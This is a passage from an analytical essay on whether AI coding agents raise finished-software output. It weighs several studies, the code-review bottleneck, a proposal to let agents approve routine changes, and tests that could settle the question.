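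Demirer and colleagues used GitHub records and attributed the later rise among early Claude Code users mainly to better models rather than to practice. In contrast, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5.

The findings may disagree partly because of differences in method. At the company, He and colleagues could detect a model's effect only by comparing employees who used AI with those who did not, and after the last release just 36 non-users remained. If a better model helped everyone at once, perhaps through AI reviewers, the comparison would miss the gain. Individuals on GitHub can also switch to a new model the day it comes out, while the company adopted new models later, on its own schedule. Practice and better models probably both helped.

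Another limitation of the comparison with computers is that it explains why gains might be late but not when they should arrive, so people can use it to excuse disappointing results in any year. It is useful only if someone specifies which routines a firm must change and shows that firms that changed them did better. The review system at He and colleagues' company is a start, but it is only one company, with unusually good conditions for adopting AI.

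### Gains that were smaller to begin with

The gap would also look large if studies overstated the rise in code. Line counts could do this, because agents write wordy code and two correct programs for the same job can differ enormously in length. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate lines and files but argue that it can't inflate pull requests or releases. They also report that the gain shrinks between written code and released software with autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. If agents had led people to split the same work into more commits and pull requests, those counts would have risen and the gap would have looked smaller.

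The paper's comparison with Docker, which has no AI, raises the question of whether the shrinking gains are specific to AI. Given the 183% rise in lines among Docker's adopters, and the same θ and σ as for autocomplete, the pass-through formula predicts gains of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later steps. The observed gains are 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. The fit is looser than for autocomplete, but the predicted and observed gains follow much the same pattern.

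A burst of ordinary human work should involve more effort at every step, so the model doesn't explain why the increase would shrink between lines of code and releases. The likelier explanation is that line counts can jump by a huge factor in a busy month, whatever its cause, while releases are rare and change slowly. The shrinking pattern is therefore weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it appears, and the slower reviews inside firms are better evidence.

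Removing the Docker effect leaves commits up by 86% but releases up by only about 8%, a wider relative gap than before.

Keen adopters distort estimates of the gains more than estimates of the gap between code written and software finished. Releases rose by a large amount with Claude Code but not with Codex. The tools could explain this difference, but Demirer and colleagues suspect that people who work in a command-line window may be more skilled and would benefit more from any tool. At the company He and colleagues studied, the developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the others. The researchers allowed for this by comparing developers with their own past, but their estimate of the average gain from adoption still ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

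Inflated self-reports explain much of the gap between the most dramatic claims and the measured gains in code, but less of the gap between gains in code and gains in finished software. Developers in METR's first trial thought they had worked faster when they had worked more slowly, but such misjudgments can't affect GitHub's counts of commits or Jira's counts of issues.

### Whether the gap will close

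Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between the rise in code and the rise in finished software may narrow. Each generation of tools has helped with later stages of production, so the bottleneck has been moving towards the end of the process. If agents come to review code and prepare releases, more of the gain in code should lead to finished software.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) takes this view furthest, arguing that agents should replace mandatory human review. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, calls the usual practice of having people approve code written by agents a dead end, because people can't read the code as fast as agents produce it. He argues that reviewers therefore approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, which slows the team without protecting it. The paper cites research on Google in which reviewing took 10% to 15% of developers'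 working hours, and older studies of Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and rarely found deep errors.

Monperrus would let agents approve most features, fixes and routine updates. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. An agent that reviews work by a similar model may miss the same mistakes, so Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree.

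The argument relies heavily on SWE-bench scores, which are poor evidence that agents can review code, since maintainers turned down many patches that passed those tests. It also concerns what should happen and offers no new data. The company where he and his colleagues work provides better support, because it has moved a long way in this direction without a visible rise in reverts. The outcome might have been different at an ordinary company with an old codebase and a small AI budget.

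Automating review as well as coding would not raise the limit on output much. If coding takes 30% of the work and review another 15%, making both instant gives at most 1.82 times the output. If agents also took over all debugging and testing, the limit would be about three times the output, using the shares in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*. To get much beyond that, they would have to reduce the time people spend in meetings, deciding what to build and talking to customers.

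Others expect the gap to last. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write online, quotes one who says that "reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", while AI output multiplies for each developer. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that produces ten plausible patches an hour, which would leave a reviewer six minutes for each. Practitioners in the first study describe a vicious circle in which a heavier load makes reviewers less motivated and their reviews shallower. Agents' code can also be harder to review because it looks clean and reviewers cannot ask a person why each choice was made.

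*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up any step other than the bottleneck doesn't speed up the whole process. The paper proposes restricting agents with detailed specifications so that they produce less code with fewer defects, and it treats automated review as equally important. A team taking this approach would accept a smaller rise in code to get a larger rise in finished work.

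The optimists have the better case on review, because one company has already shown that it can shift most of the review load, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger than those in any of these studies. Outside review, the pessimists' case is better. Agents can't make customers want another feature, and even a stronger model can't read a requirement that nobody recorded, though it may know when to ask. The gap between code written and software released will probably narrow well before the gap between software released and software used.

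### Observations that would settle it

Each explanation implies something that researchers could look for and mostly haven't.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Finished work rises soon after a firm lets AI approve routine changes |
| Checkable goals | Within one firm, gains are larger in well-tested code than in poorly tested code of the same age |
| Limited demand | New apps that a store shows to randomly chosen users win as many of them as older apps did |
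| Uncounted benefits | Working hours fall, or internal tools multiply, while releases stay flat |
| Reorganization | Gains keep growing for teams that stay on the same model |
| Inflated gains | The rise in code shrinks sharply when chance decides who gets an agent |

Demirer and colleagues suggest that app usage is flat because the new apps are either worse or hard to find. The demand test would also distinguish between these explanations by showing whether users keep the new apps once they see them.

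The test of bottlenecks is the most useful because much of the data for it probably exists already. He and his colleagues know when their company began handing review to AI, but not how many features it finished. Chen and Stratton have counts of finished issues and epics at 718 firms, which presumably adopted AI review at different times. Comparing early and late adopters would show whether finished work rises once people no longer have to read every change. If review gets faster and finished work still doesn't rise, something else must be limiting it, perhaps deciding what to build or finding customers who want it.
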